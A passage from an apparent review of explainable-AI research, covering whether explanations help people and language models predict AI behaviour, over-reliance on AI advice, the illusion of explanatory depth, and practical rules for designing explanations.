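| Mayne and colleagues | Predict the answer for a record with one or two changes | Five language models | 4–11 |
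| Hong and Roth, passages | Predict the exact answer to another question on the passage | GPT-5-mini | 18–24 with step-by-step reasoning, 3–4 with justifications |

The benefit of an explanation appears to depend most on who does the predicting. In Hong and Roth's first study, explanations raised language models' scores at least seven times as much as people's. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the language models could decline to guess. If that counted as an error, an explanation that only made them more willing to answer would raise their scores. Even so, the language models predicted differently from the participants. On the questions that both attempted, they agreed only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

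Whether explanations help also depends on the task. In Mayne and colleagues' test, each record lists a fixed set of features and the new record changes one or two of them, so an explanation that names the important features is easy to apply. Hong and Roth's related questions could introduce new facts or overturn an assumption in the original question. When a question overturned an assumption, people predicted only 36 per cent correctly without explanations and 40 per cent with them, both worse than guessing.

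An explanation sometimes improves predictions of a model only because it helps the predictor with the task. In one question about a passage, a small model's reasoning included the fact that the text never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini had been about to predict that the model would give a founding date for that office, but with the reasoning it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact about the passage would have been just as useful for predicting any other competent reader.

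Hong and Roth tested how common this is by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model. Llama-3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama-3 itself by 24 points and predictions of the other two models by 18 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama-3.

Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check, replacing each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell slightly but consistently across all five model families, even when the replacement came from a stronger model. The largest drop was for the GPT-5 family, from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. For Gemma 3, the gain fell from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks.

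That reading seems fair, but the difference is small. About nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that had no access to the first model's computation. Language models learn from much the same text and probably use similar criteria for heart disease, so one model's reasons are a good guide to another's behaviour.

This affects what the gain can measure. Mayne and colleagues propose the gain as a test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They have good reason to want a new test, since older ones plant a misleading hint in the question and check whether the model reports using it, but newer models are rarely misled by such hints. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that another common method, deleting the words an explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes,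 is unsuitable for self-explanations.

But an explanation can help prediction without being faithful, as the replacement explanations did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's utility, or whether it helps someone reach a goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility. The gain directly measures utility for prediction, but only the part of it that disappears when another model writes the explanation is good evidence of faithfulness.

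### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers use language models as predictors because experiments with people are slow and expensive. Mayne and colleagues' 7,000 pairs of records, each with 18 models to predict, would take a very large number of volunteers. But a language model can often already do the task whose results it has to predict. If it has to predict how a classifier will label a film review, it can work out whether the review is positive without using the explanation.

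In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that classifies short biographies by profession. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Given only a description of the task and the names of the categories, language models scored above 70 per cent on several datasets, so they must have repeated at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Presumably ambiguous texts lead both kinds of model to the same wrong answers.

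Adding examples and explanations changed few of these predictions. On one set of film reviews, the language models gave the true label nearly every time, whatever else the prompt contained. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method listed words that counted against the category "dentist" ("Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty") and another listed words that counted for it ("D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth"), yet both methods scored 71.2 per cent. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. A test that gives such different explanations the same score is of little use for choosing between methods, though Poché and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the language models ignored the explanations.

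One remedy is to hide the names of the categories, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the predictor has to learn what the label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with an "explanation" that only gives the name of the category. It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it leaks the fact that Class_0 means surgeon, and it beat every real method. They recommend using more items that the classifier gets wrong and including this empty explanation in every such test, so that researchers can see how much of a score comes from leaks.

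Comparing accuracy with and without explanations, as Mayne and colleagues do, removes some of the problem, because a predictor that can solve the task unaided will do so in both conditions. But a language model still differs from a human predictor. A model with medical knowledge may gain little from an explanation that would teach a lay reader a lot. It can also weigh ten features at once without tiring, so it may benefit from the sort of detail that was too much for people given the eight-feature apartment formula. Using a model in place of people could therefore make an explanation look more or less useful to people than it is.

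Using several language models is only a partial safeguard. Three of the four that Poché and colleagues compared agreed on about 85 per cent of predictions, so they may make the same mistakes. A better check would be to give people Mayne and colleagues' patient records, with half the people reading the model's own explanation and half reading a different model's.

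## Why explanations can raise confidence without understanding

GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's participants much more confident in their predictions but barely more accurate. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had described a similar gap, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They showed that people think they know how a zipper or a can opener works until they have to explain it.

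### The illusion of explanatory depth

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood how 48 things work. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after writing explanations than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is more than general overconfidence.

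One cause seems to be that people who can name the parts of a system feel that they know how it works. Another is that people are unsure what a complete explanation would contain, so a gap in one is harder to notice than not knowing the capital of Peru. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks "How does this work?" about a Bluetooth speaker usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, and may feel that pairing instructions fully answer the question.

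In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers and colleagues (2023) report that after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also said they knew less about how snow forms. Their three preregistered studies cast doubt on the long-held assumption that writing an explanation lowers people's ratings of their own understanding because it exposes gaps in what they know about that object. A lower rating may instead reflect a general loss of confidence, and it is not necessarily more accurate than the first one.

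### Felt and tested understanding of an AI

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people using an AI. They asked participants to rate their own understanding and also tested it. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI predicted each borrower's risk of default. The AI was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here, 100).

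The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs. Every prediction starts from 32 per cent, the share of loans in the data that defaulted, and each fact about the borrower moves it up or down. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven points. The starting figure and the shifts add up exactly to the prediction. The same fact can have a different effect on another borrower because the model combines facts in complicated ways.

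Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it online by themselves. They explored the explanations, wrote down how they thought the model worked, and took an eight-question test on its predictions. After each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the inputs and 7 meant also knowing how they interact. The average ratings were:

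| After this stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group lowered their ratings when they had to write an explanation, as in the original experiments. The online group showed no significant drop until they saw their results, and then 67 per cent of them lowered their rating. The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, and the moderated group averaged 2.85.

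After the second stage, the online group's ratings of their own understanding had risen significantly, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported that the explanations improved understanding. By the end, the group rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. The study shows that people felt they had learned more than they could use. It cannot show whether the explanations taught them anything, because nobody took the test without explanations.

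Participants who thought aloud showed how this happens. They noticed that the inputs interacted but often misjudged how much. One concluded from a few cases that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and missed that other inputs, such as gender, also affected those predictions. Each explanation was correct for the borrower it described, but participants could not tell how far to generalise from it.

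### Preferred explanations and useful ones

A prediction test reveals this kind of overconfidence, but it may not show how people use explanations when they make decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. An AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75 per cent of the time. It explained its judgements by showing four similar plates for half of the meals and listing the main ingredients it had recognised for the other half.

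In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. They were right 64 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62 per cent preferred the similar plates. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Among those who saw explanations, 63 per cent preferred the ingredient lists, and 65 per cent trusted the AI more when it gave them. But the ingredient lists made the AI's errors harder to catch. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer only 48 per cent of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63 per cent with similar plates.

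The researchers suspect that people found the ingredient lists hard work and accepted the advice so they wouldn't have to read them closely. People can't do that in a prediction test, where the explanation is their main source of information. A follow-up with 11 people supports this. They judged meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention, and 8 preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction test did.

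The explanations helped overall. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its advice alone, and 74 per cent with advice and explanations. The group that got advice alone had only 19 people, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### Longer answers from language models

A language model can produce a fluent justification for any answer, including a wrong one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know what they can easily find with a search engine or an AI, and may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one when they trust its source.

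In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 people could judge a language model's answers from its explanations. Participants read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer, which users normally don't see.

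They used a measure of discrimination called AUC:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination between right and wrong answers gives 1. Suppose someone gives two right answers confidence ratings of 90 and 60 per cent, and two wrong answers 80 and 50. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so her AUC is 0.75. If longer explanations make her add ten points to every rating, she becomes more confident but no better at spotting errors, and her AUC is still 0.75.

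Participants were more confident after long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than after short ones of 24 to 34 words, and least confident when they saw only a statement of how sure the model was. Their AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance), was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could easily be chance. With the models' default explanations, people scored about 0.59 or 0.60, while the models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

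One explanation in the study shows why it can be hard to judge an answer by the reasons given for it. The question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity", but in one version it justified this with the false claim that velocity is conserved in collisions. The collision actually conserves momentum. A reader who knew enough to spot the mistake might have rejected a correct answer.

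People also overestimated how often the models were right, but the study's design may have exaggerated this. It used questions covering a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. The models are also old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). High confidence in a newer model would more often be justified, but that alone would not make its remaining errors easier to spot.

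Steyvers and colleagues found that changing the wording of explanations could partly fix the problem. They had the models begin some explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then kept only the judgments where the wording matched the model's confidence. People judged the reliability of those answers better. Their own answers did not improve, because most of them did not know the subjects. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Stringham and colleagues had a similar result when they taught people about a model's failures.

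### Explanations and joint decisions

Reliance is how far a person follows a machine's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow good advice and reject bad advice. An explanation can increase reliance without making it more appropriate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's advice did better than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve their performance further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

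Accepting more of an AI's answers can still raise a person's score. Suppose she would get 60 of 100 questions right alone and the AI gets 80 right. If an explanation persuades her to accept every answer, she gets 80, even though she cannot tell the good advice from the bad. If the AI also gets 60, accepting every answer leaves her score unchanged, and if it gets 50, her score falls by ten points. A higher joint score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has improved anyone's understanding.

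Reviews of these experiments distinguish two comparisons:

augmentation = performance of person and AI together − performance of the person alone

synergy = performance of person and AI together − performance of whichever is better alone

With the photographs of meals, people scored 46 per cent alone, the AI scored 75 per cent alone, and people with the AI's advice and explanations scored 74 per cent. People with this help scored 28 points higher than people alone (the augmentation), but one point lower than the AI alone (a synergy of minus one).

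*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference (Hedges' g) was −0.23 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between experiments with different scoring, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Combinations did better than the stronger party when people were better than the AI alone, and worse when the AI was better. Results did not differ significantly between experiments with explanations and those without.

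The same three researchers updated the work in October 2026. Most of the earlier experiments used older kinds of AI, while Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, include only generative AI, and the two sets of studies barely overlap. The results are similar:

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 figure for augmentation comes from 420 papers, but the figure for synergy could use only the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. The two estimates of synergy are too uncertain to show that it has become worse. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values could change.

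This time, explanations were associated with larger augmentation. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and they report no matching result for synergy. Augmentation was also larger when the AI was stronger than the person. Both findings could arise because explanations mainly persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right, or because explanations really help. Telling these apart requires scoring people separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as Buçinca and colleagues did with the meals.

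### Explanations that make checking easier

Some researchers reply that the usual experiments use explanations that are too hard to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, accepting the advice without reading it is a reasonable way to save time.

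In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong advice. Explanations made people less likely to accept it when checking the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. A difficult maze may take minutes to solve, but people can quickly see whether a route drawn on it runs through a wall.

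Drawing on earlier experiments, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that describing the machine's reasoning is useful only if it helps the person do this. The meal experiment fits their argument. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the similar plates it displayed were of fries, so a person could see the mistake without knowing anything about nutrition.

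Such an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the program's reasoning. A route that reaches the exit is good however the program found it, just as a verified proof is valid even if nobody can follow it.

Fok and Weld also argue that in most tasks, no explanation can make an answer easy to verify. A lender has to wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and no list of reasons can confirm the prediction when the loan is made. The maze studies show that people will check an answer when checking is easy, but answers to mazes are unusually easy to check.

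### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing tries to change the user's behaviour instead of the explanation. The simplest version makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. If the machine's answer differs from theirs, they have a reason to examine it. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made their best decisions this way, but also note that forcing does not always work.

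In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing designs, which prompt people to think for themselves before accepting an AI's advice, with 199 people. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, and the benefit was greater for people who generally enjoy thinking hard. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chose its design from satisfaction surveys would probably reject the most effective one.

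Careful thought also takes time. Chromik and colleagues' moderated participants spent about 28 minutes exploring, writing and taking the test, twice as long as the online group. Their predictions were significantly closer to the model's, but on average they answered only about 0.2 more questions correctly. The two groups also came from different populations, so moderation may not account for all of the difference.

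Forcing people to answer first also makes sense only if their answer is worth comparing with the machine's. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study knew too little physics or history for that. Experts know more, but their training may lead them to reject something new that a machine has found. If Redmond had been required to commit to his first judgment of move 37, he might have been slower to accept that it was a good move.

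## How to design explanations people can use

Making people answer first changes how they use an explanation. A designer can also change what the explanation contains, how long it is, and which examples come with it. Experiments show that such changes can help people learn from a machine, but also that a correct explanation can leave people worse at a task than no explanation.

### Why this rather than that

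*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They expect a few causes out of many, often the unusual ones. When they explain something, they adjust the explanation to what they think the listener already knows. Miller complained that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

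The navigation app shows how this differs from listing feature weights. Suppose the app multiplies each input by a weight to get a number of minutes, then adds the minutes up. These figures are made up:

| Input | Main road | Back street | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Queue at the level crossing | 9 | 0 | −9 |
| Traffic lights | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Speed bumps | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
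| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Time of day | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| School term | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 20.5 | 13.5 | −7 |

A driver asks why the app chose the back street. The full list of factors for that street is accurate but nearly useless, because the largest is distance, which counts against the back street, and the real reason, the queue, appears as a zero because the back street doesn't have one. Comparing the two roads removes rain, time of day and school term, which are the same for both. Four factors remain, and the queue outweighs the other three combined, so the app could display, "The back street is longer, but it avoids a nine-minute queue at the level crossing." A commuter would need only the word "queue", while a visitor might need to know where the crossing is. If the driver had asked why the app didn't choose the ring road, the queue might be irrelevant.

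A driver who is given only one cause can't predict what the app will do when the queue is shorter, much as Hase and Bansal's students could not tell what would happen without the word "bittersweet". Without the queue, the back street is two minutes slower than the main road, so adding "the app would choose the main road if the queue were under two minutes" gives the driver a rule for other days.

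Miller's review is good evidence that people ask for contrastive explanations, but weaker evidence that they learn more from them. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which people understood a system better after reading why it did something than after reading why it did not do something else. The back-street sentence gives both kinds of reason. A designer also has to guess which alternative the person has in mind, unless the person can ask. This is one reason Sokol and Flach want explanations to be a two-way exchange.

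### Length and new terms

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. Participants used sets of if-then rules about the preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they knew about real food or medicine. They had to work out the output, check a suggested one, or say whether changing an input would make a difference. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined terms, and how often the same inputs reappeared.

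More complex explanations generally slowed people down. New terms slowed them the most, and repeated inputs the least. Accuracy changed little, probably because people could reread the rules for as long as they needed. Someone who has to remember an explanation, or who has ten seconds to decide, might make mistakes instead.

A new term can also make an explanation much shorter. Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 cognitive science students small logic programs that defined family relations without naming them. To define "great-grandparent" using only "father" and "mother", a program needs eight rules, one for each possible line of descent. With an extra term for "parent", it needs three. The students saw this term only as "p1" and had to work out its meaning. They then answered seven questions about each relation, such as whether it held between two people in a family tree.

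The shorter programs helped very little. The most promising result was for "great-grandparent" when "father" and "mother" also had meaningless labels, and even that could have been chance (p = 0.09). Scores differed much more between students who worked out what a relation was and those who did not. Students who correctly named "grandparent" averaged 6.6 out of 7, against 5.0 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, the averages were 5.8 and 3.1.

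Students may have found the right name because they already understood the program, so these differences don't prove that names help. However, in a pilot with 16 computing students at Imperial College London, some wrote down names for the relations before answering any questions, without being asked, presumably because it made the questions easier. A designer who needs a new term should therefore give it a meaningful name and check that the term saves readers more work than it adds.

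### Choosing examples for a learner

A machine can also show examples and let the person infer the rule. Random examples often fit several rules, so the choice matters. In Bayesian teaching, the teacher works out what a learner would conclude from each possible set of examples and favours the sets that lead to the right conclusion. If h is the right hypothesis and D is a set of examples, then:

P(teacher shows D) = P(learner infers h from D) ÷ (the sum of P(learner infers h from D′) over every set D′ the teacher could show)

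This version assumes that the teacher has no other reason to prefer one set to another.

Suppose a lender's program rejects everyone who earns less than $30,000. The learner knows there is a cut-off and thinks it is equally likely to be $20,000, $30,000 or $40,000. Four applicants earn $15,000, $25,000, $35,000 and $45,000, and the teacher can show the learner the program's decisions on two of them.

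| Incomes of the pair (thousands) | Cut-offs still possible (thousands) | Learner's probability for $30,000 | Chance that the teacher shows this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 35 | 30 | 1 | 30% |
| 15 and 25 | 30, 40 | 1/2 | 15% |
| 25 and 45 | 30, 40 | 1/2 | 15% |
| 15 and 35 | 20, 30 | 1/2 | 15% |
| 35 and 45 | 20, 30 | 1/2 | 15% |
| 15 and 45 | 20, 30, 40 | 1/3 | 10% |

The third column adds up to 3⅓, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth. After a random pair, the learner's probability for the right cut-off averages 56 per cent. The Bayesian teacher raises it to 63 per cent. Because this teacher chooses pairs in proportion to how useful they are, it still shows the least useful pair one time in ten, so a designer who wants the best result could always show the most useful pair.

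The method depends on how accurately the teacher understands what the learner believes. Suppose the learner also suspects that the program rejects part-time workers. If the applicant on $25,000 works part-time and the one on $35,000 works full-time, the learner can't tell from the "best" pair whether income or working hours explains the program's decisions.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested the approach in *Mitigating Belief Projection in Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. People predicted which of two categories an AI would assign to an image. Without help, they expected the AI to agree with them, much as He and colleagues' participants expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching weakened this assumption and improved their predictions.

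Whole example images helped people predict the AI's correct answers in unfamiliar categories, while heat maps helped them spot its errors in familiar ones. The first result makes sense because a person who doesn't know what a category looks like first needs to see some members of it. In *Explainable AI for Medical Imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues applied the method to an AI that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays. Medical experts who saw the explanations could predict its diagnoses and were more willing to approve the correct ones than the wrong ones. Schut and colleagues also taught with carefully chosen examples, using chess positions.

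### Michie's three criteria

These experiments tested whether people could predict an AI. A person may instead want to learn to do what the machine does. Donald Michie, who in the 1960s designed a matchbox machine that learned noughts and crosses, proposed three criteria for machine learning in 1988:

- Weak: the system makes better predictions as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as a set of rules.
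- Ultra-strong: it also teaches this to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

Muggleton and colleagues say that most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. The ultra-strong criterion is demanding because people who get an explanation must do better than people who study the data without one. Some Go professionals have improved by practising with programs that state no rules, but this does not count as ultra-strong learning, which must also meet the strong criterion that the program state its rules.

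Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion by disguising the grandparent relation as a problem in made-up chemistry. Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, found the definition. People could not work it out from the examples alone, but they correctly applied Metagol's definition to new cases. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone states them.

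The experiment shows that people can use a rule they failed to find, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from machines. But every participant already knew the relation under another name, so it is harder to say whether people could also use an idea that nobody has had before.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Three years later, members of the same group measured what happens when the rules get longer. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, define the effect of an explanation as:

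effect = accuracy after studying the machine's explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

An explanation is beneficial if its effect is above zero and harmful if it is below. The test used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource. The disguise mattered because three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. The adults in those trials already knew the game, and the explanations overwhelmed the schoolchildren.

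A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules count "pairs", meaning two parts of a winning set whose third part is still free:

- To win in one move, complete a set.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs while your opponent has none. The opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and the position after the block must be one you can win with the two-move rule.

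Two groups of 29 online participants took a test, studied nine practice positions and took a second test. Both groups learned what a pair was and found out which practice moves were right. One group also saw MIPlain's rules as text and as highlights on the board, including what was wrong with the worse move (for example, "Not enough pair(s)").

The explanations helped people find two-move wins (p = 0.028), made no difference to one-move wins, and made people worse at three-move wins (p = 0.005). All the explanations were correct and compared a good move with a bad one, so a correct, contrastive explanation can still make people play worse. Ai and colleagues think that people learned only part of the three-move rule. A player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets the rest may play worse than one who simply looks ahead.

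They account for the three results with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions:

1. The rule must be short enough to learn. Otherwise the explanation is harmful.
2. Using the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. Otherwise the explanation brings no benefit.

For the first condition, they treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules. The largest search that everyone in a group can manage is:

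B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of separate clauses that everyone can take in, p is the number of basic terms, m is the number of templates for building a clause, and j is the most conditions a template allows. In the Island Game m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. Ai and colleagues estimated from what participants wrote about their strategies that the online group could handle two clauses and a group of students four. That gives limits of 1,024 and about a million possibilities. The three-move strategy has seven clauses, giving about 34 billion possibilities.

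The second condition compares how many symbols a person must keep in mind with and without the rule. The one-move rule tells a player to find the winning move, which they would do anyway, so it doesn't reduce that number. With the two-move rule, a player counts pairs instead of checking every possible reply. It is the only one of the three rules that meets both conditions.

The window fits the results well, but its limits came from participants' answers in the same study, so the experiment did not test it independently. Three kinds of win are also very few cases for such a precise formula. A further trial compared seven students who had explanations with two who did not, which is too few to settle anything. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence that the window explains it, and Ai and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

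### Teaching the parts first

A teacher can break up a rule that is too long to learn at once. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a sorting method commonly taught to computing students. Their participants, who had no programming background, had to arrange objects by weight, comparing two at a time on a balance.

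Merging combines two rows that are already in order. The learner compares the lightest item left in each row, takes the lighter of the two, and repeats. Merge sort builds a full ordering from this one skill. Starting from 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, it goes as follows:

1. Merge neighbouring items into pairs: 4 6, 2 5 and 1 3.
2. Merge the first two pairs: 2 4 5 6, with 1 3 left over.
3. Merge what remains: 1 2 3 4 5 6.

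This takes nine comparisons, while weighing every item against every other takes 15.

People who learned merging before sorting sorted better than those who learned them in the opposite order. They also came up with divide-and-conquer strategies (splitting a problem into smaller ones and combining the results) on their own. When people also saw explanations generated from machine-learned rules, they adapted their strategies and performed better.

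The cognitive window offers a reason why learning merging before sorting can help. A learning program needs five rules to define sorting from scratch, but only three if it already has a definition of merging. A person who has learned to merge likewise has less left to work out. Ai and colleagues claim only that this order works better for some tasks. Merging is a component of merge sort, but a strategy that a neural network has learned may not divide into parts so neatly.

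### From one model to another

People often use several related models, and may assume that an explanation of one applies to the next. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, propose explaining the second model by how it differs from the first. They approximate each model with a weighted sum, as in the navigation example, and relate the two lists of weights with one formula:

new weights = A × old weights + b

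A is a table of multipliers and b is a list of amounts to add. The formula covers three situations:

- The cases change, so the explanation adds something to the old weights. One model prices small houses at $63,000 per thousand square feet and large ones at $240,000, a difference of $177,000.
- The prediction changes, so it multiplies them. Going from diabetes to heart disease, body mass index keeps the same weight and age counts 1.6 times as much. Average blood sugar counts about a fifth as much, and in the opposite direction.
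- The inputs change, so it converts them. Body mass index, for example, becomes a combination of weight and height.

During training, the method penalises changes in the weights, so most stay the same and a person has less to remember. These weights need careful reading. The blood-sugar figure, for example, describes a simplified stand-in for a neural network and is not medical advice.

Wang and colleagues first tested a change of prediction with 400 people, using health risks and air pollution. Everyone saw the first model's weights when judging its cases. For the second model, each person saw either no explanation, the first model's weights, the second model's weights, or the first model's weights with the changes marked. Those who saw the changes marked generally did best at predicting the weighted sum, remembering the second model's weights and describing how the two models were related.

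The benefit was less consistent for health risks than for air pollution. For health risks, the type of explanation did not significantly affect prediction accuracy overall, though its effect depended on which of the two models people were predicting. In interviews with a separate group of students, those who saw no explanation of the second model tended to reuse what they had learned about the first.

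A second, harder experiment with 222 people changed the inputs, and the conversion needed a grid of numbers. For health risks, people who saw the grid predicted the second model no better than people who saw only its own weights, although they better understood how the inputs were related. In interviews, six of the 11 students who used the grid found it clear, while others found it overwhelming. In both experiments, ratings of helpfulness and ease of use mostly did not differ between explanations, even where performance did.

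These participants had more help and more reason to try than most users would, because the screen did the arithmetic when they entered weights and they earned a bonus for accuracy. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment study, the screen did not do the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues limit the method to closely related subjects. They warn that a false pattern in one model can distort the explanation of the other, because the method fits both lists of weights together.

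### Rules for designers

These results support some practical rules, though several rest on one or two studies of simple tasks.

- Explain the choice against the alternative the person has in mind, and state what would reverse it. Miller's review supports the contrast. The "bittersweet" failure shows why the second part matters.
- Write rules that a person can read separately. Muggleton and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's categories three times as accurately from independent rules as from a chain in which each rule depended on those before it.
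- Add a new term only if it replaces a lot of text, and give it a meaningful name. Lage and colleagues' participants lost more time to new terms than to other kinds of complexity, and students who could name a relation answered more questions about it correctly.
- Give the explanation with a case to work on. Ai and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which verbal instruction often failed to help learners who did not have the problem in front of them, and others in which explanation combined with practice worked well.
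- Leave out explanations that save no effort, and split up those that are too long to remember. The one-move and three-move rules in the Island Game support the two halves of this advice, and the sorting study suggests teaching a component first.
- When a person moves to a related model, mark what has changed, provided the changes are few. This worked better when Wang and colleagues rescaled familiar weights than when they converted one set of inputs into another.
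- Choose examples for a particular kind of learner, then try them on real ones. The sorting paper points out that methods for choosing teaching examples usually assume perfect knowledge of how the student learns and what the student already knows, which no real teacher has.
- Compare people who get the explanation with people who get only examples, and score easy and hard cases separately. In the Island Game, a single average could have hidden both the gain on two-move wins and the loss on three-move wins.

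## Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's chess ideas

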